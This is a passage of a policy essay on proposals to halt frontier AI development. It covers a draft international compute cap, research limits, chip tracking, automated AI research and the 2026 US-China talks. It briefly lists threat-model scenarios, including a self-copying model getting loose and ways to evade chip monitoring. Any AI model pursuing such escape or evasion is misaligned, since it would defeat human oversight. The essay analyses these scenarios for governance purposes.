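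Employees have no formal power over training runs, but companies need their skills and can't replace them quickly. Altman spoke to staff about a joint pause after several resignations and public warnings from former researchers, which suggests he was responding at least partly to this pressure. But employees can also use their influence against a pause. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman brought him back. Many employees also hold shares whose value depends on the company keeping up with its rivals.

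Their influence will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, but it hasn't disappeared yet. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI's agents completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they still needed human help more than half the time.

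## A proposed international cap on training compute

Employees have no power beyond their own company, and a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A country that pauses alone has the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

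They have instead drafted a proposed international agreement. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argued in a 2025 book that building artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The agreement would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Many researchers are less pessimistic than MIRI, but worry about extreme outcomes is common. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

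### What the draft would ban

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one above which the EU places extra duties on developers. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly four and five times the limit to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous. They also expect better methods to make models trained with that much compute more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

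The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, which other powerful states could join. The other parts of the draft are meant to make the ban enforceable, and each closes a gap left by the others.

| Part of the draft | What would go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| A ban on large training runs | Developers would keep scaling up in the open |
| Existing chips gathered in monitored data centers | Nobody could tell whether a banned run was under way |
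| Tracking of newly made chips | Buyers could build up a hidden stock |
| Limits on research into general AI | Small clusters would come to do what large ones do now |
| Mutual inspection | Each government would suspect the other of cheating and stop complying |
| Export controls and sanctions against outsiders | Development would move to a country that hadn't joined |

Governments or companies have already tried most of these levers separately. Buyers evaded export controls on chips through smuggling and rented data centers because the controls provided no inspectors at the destination. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training but did not restrict other labs.

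The limits on chips and on research depend on each other most closely. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored data centers. Running for a year at 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, so they would take five years to reach the banned amount. GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much compute as they provide in a year. If training methods become 3× more efficient each year after GPT-4's release, then from about mid-2027 the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in a year. At 6× a year, they already could. If methods kept improving, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which the paper considers wrong even if it were possible.

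The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or help people evade monitoring. According to the paper, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

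This arrangement has a gap. A cluster of 16 H100s can pass 10²² operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in about 18 days. Nobody would be monitoring the cluster, so for runs of that size the approval rule would depend on honesty or informers.

### How much research a cap on compute would stop

The case for restricting research, the most controversial part of the plan, rests partly on a study by one of the draft's authors. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining that went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each paper that introduced an improvement, Barnett calculated the total operations needed to train every model in the paper and the combined speed of the chips used. Some papers didn't give enough information to calculate both figures.

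"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat all of its experiments in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

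Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could still have developed under a cap. About half would have remained possible if each project could use no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half if each project had no more than eight H100s. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that many H100s unmonitored, so its limit on chips would not have prevented most of this research. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same about American export controls, because China already has enough chips for this kind of work.

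These discoveries took more compute than his figures show. Papers describe experiments that worked, so he couldn't count the failures. He also didn't count the later, larger tests of whether an idea still worked in a big model. The study leaves out everything that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept to themselves, and all training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that both companies paused in 2026. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably find ways to test the same ideas with less.

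A bigger problem is that the study counts every improvement equally. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain to two changes, one of them the Transformer, that help more in larger training runs. The Transformer took very little compute to discover but needs a lot to deliver its full benefit. A cap on training would take away much of the benefit of such ideas even if people could still discover them, so it could slow progress considerably more than a count of 36 discoveries suggests.

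It is harder to say how long that would last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that recent methods may favour large runs because labs have been paying for them. Under a cap, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs. Few people have looked seriously for such methods, so nobody knows how much there is to find. This uncertainty is probably the best argument for the draft's research limits.

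Caps may also affect research more in future. Among improvements that took significant computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1×, both faster than chips got cheaper. If those trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would then hinder about half of these projects, although it would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025. The 2028 projections are extrapolated from a few dozen papers. The draft agreement also limits individual training runs rather than a project's total, so a team could legally spread 10²⁴ operations over a hundred approved runs. Inspectors would therefore have to stop banned research when deciding which runs to approve.

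### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that don't want such an agreement now could still impose one later. He describes fifteen developments that would make that harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversing it would be | Development |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving |
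| | New kinds of AI need far less training compute, or models gain dangerous abilities from longer inference |
| | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| | Someone releases such a model, or a thief copies it |
| | A model that can run and copy itself without human help gets loose |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips |
| | Chip production spreads to more places |
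| | Developers learn to train large models across many small sites |
| | Limits on research fail |
| | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public strongly supports more of it |
| | Power in the world shifts, or the US and China go to war |
| Possible | Someone finds a way to fool the monitoring of chips |
| | AI companies gain political influence |
| | States refuse inspection |
| | Threats against violators aren't credible |

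All five developments in the top group involve ideas or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are expensive physical objects that only a few factories can make, so a government that has lost track of them can at least search for them.

The developments also make one another worse. For example, a country with untracked chips gains more from each new algorithm, and countries that fear falling behind have more reason to refuse inspectors. Barnett doesn't say when any of this would become irreversible, because he thinks nobody can know until afterwards. He therefore wants governments to act early, starting with measures that cost much less than a halt. They could record who owns large numbers of chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, and make developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents.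 His uncertainty about the timing supports these cheaper steps better than it supports an immediate ban, which would be very costly if the danger turned out to be decades away.

Current American policy works against one of his recommendations. He wants small buyers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of owning chips, so that inspectors could find most of the hardware in a few places. The US rule of November 2026 restricts such renting by Chinese companies. The rule may protect the American lead, but it also gives China another reason to acquire its own chips and build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track.

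### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold such a model, and the draft agreement allows 16 outside the monitored data centers. If someone published a dangerous model of that size, anyone with half a million dollars could run it on unmonitored chips.

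Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. During training, a developer normally puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves additional copies. A government that waited until a catastrophically dangerous model existed would therefore have to watch every cluster able to run it. Barnett would rather such a model were never trained, because he thinks this monitoring would be much harder than restricting training.

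The draft can let people keep using today's models only if those models aren't already too dangerous. Barnett assumed in August 2026 that they weren't. But his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that could substantially help to build one, and by then AI companies were using their models to do a good deal of their research. On 1 September OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber ability. The case for controlling only training is getting weaker, though Astra's rating doesn't mean it could cause the kind of catastrophe Barnett has in mind. Controlling inference too would be more intrusive and would burden ordinary users more.

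### Whether AI research will still depend on people

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Reuters. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure needs independent checking. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by people, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

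Better models can speed up research, which then produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues derive the 15% threshold given in the first section, above which this loop would keep accelerating by itself, from a product of three quantities:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points of capability from better methods > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort put into improving it have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's capabilities index when its effective compute is multiplied by 2.7. The middle quantity, the proportional increase in research for each point, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

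The estimate of 9% per point for recent models comes from spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's engineers, over a rise of 16 points. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point, well below the threshold. All these figures rely on workers' own impressions, and none measures the output of a whole lab. The gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

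Even a gain above 15% might not last. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that each take half of a lab's compute, and AI finds a way to do one of them without any compute. Efficiency doubles, then stops improving unless AI can also speed up the other job. Experiments might become the bottleneck because they need chips, or the lab might run short of good data. AI might also become excellent at tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, but stay mediocre at deciding which large experiment to try. Full automation of research would therefore not necessarily cause an explosion in AI capabilities.

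Automation would reduce AI's dependence on researchers long before it removed the dependence on people who own the chips, supply the electricity and pay for both. This would badly weaken the parts of the draft that rely on scientists, because inspectors learn little from interviewing staff if machines are doing the work, and the controls on chips would matter more. Large-scale automated research would also be more visible than human research in one respect, because it needs many chips in data centers, while a person can think anywhere. To detect it, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training.

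### Power, benefits and cheating

The draft would give governments a lot of power over science. Officials would approve training runs, keep track of researchers and decide which subjects they may study, with the US and Chinese governments at the top. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This assumes somebody can make a superintelligence obey them, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone can do soon. It also doesn't address the more ordinary fear that officials would abuse the system. When the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, it gave no public criteria and offered no appeal. A body that approved training runs in the same way could easily favour companies it liked. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and decisions shared between countries. These would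 help, but the draft leaves much of the detail for later.

People would also lose any benefits of better general-purpose models. Some valuable research could continue. AlphaFold 2, for example, was small enough that its developers could have applied for approval. But over several decades the losses in medicine and economic growth might be enormous. Investors who paid for chips and data centers expecting models to keep getting better would lose too. How much loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a halt would reduce that chance. The authors think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the halt. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer outside testing and better security.

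It is also unclear when the halt would end. The proposal suggests lifting it once researchers have a record of several years of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. But researchers would have to show this without building the systems they most need to test, and a government that wanted to keep the restrictions could always say the evidence wasn't good enough.

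A government could cheat on the cap, but not easily. To train a model with 10²⁶ operations in a year, a hundred times the limit, it would need to hide about 8,000 H100s drawing around 10 megawatts. The chips would fit inside an ordinary industrial plant. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers have brought more than fifty times that many chips into China. It is uncertain whether the resulting model would be better than existing ones, because developers no longer publish how much compute their best models took. A secret project would also need skilled researchers, whose disappearance from their usual work might attract attention.

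A country could also cheat openly. If it expelled inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, which would give other governments very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give governments a decade or more of warning, but it would end most of the everyday uses of AI that make the plan tolerable. The plan relies instead on inspection and the threat of punishment, which could go beyond sanctions to disrupting the project itself. That threat is much less believable against China or the United States than against a small country.

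Smaller developers might get round the limits by linking many permitted clusters. About 500 groups of 16 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations a year and would cost roughly $250 million, which many companies could afford. Communication between the sites would slow training, but researchers at frontier labs and elsewhere keep reducing the amount needed. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or lowering the limit of 16 chips. Barnett notes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic, and lower limits would bring more universities and small firms under inspection.

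### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held three summits in 2026 without publicly discussing anything like an international cap on training compute. After the second, in Washington in September, they said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

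President Trump said at the same time that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to open up to a country that was behind. His estimate is longer than the seven-month average in Epoch AI's figures, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact length, because a leading country that agrees to stop gives up the chance to pull further ahead.

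The plan might preserve much of the American lead, although the draft concedes that it would give that lead up. American companies could keep running the models they already have, while Chinese labs could no longer train models of the same size. That might make the plan easier to accept in Washington than the draft suggests, and harder in Beijing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks on 10 November, shortly before the third summit. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

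Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and make sure people always control it. The same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. China's official account of the talks includes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US had issued its rule on rented compute, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) called the rule a new source of friction.

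Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed on one substantive limit: people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. But in the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American labs had to keep their lead over China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

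This military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but doesn't limit training. It would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders can't see whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine had chosen. Large training runs would be easier to verify because they need buildings, chips and electricity that inspectors can look for.

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are closer to what the draft proposes. Its agreement would be introduced in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures and restricting training only later. A sensible next step would be for each country to tell the other where its main AI data centers are, as Barnett suggests. Neither appears to have offered this by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami later that month.

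The history of arms control gives some reason to hope that rival countries would accept inspections, but not that they would agree quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons under the START treaty of 1991, despite deep distrust, after negotiating on and off for nine years. If AI methods improved 3× a year for that long, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000. A limit of 10²⁴ operations chosen at the start of such talks would be far too high by the end, so negotiators would need either to agree on research limits early or to set the compute limit last.
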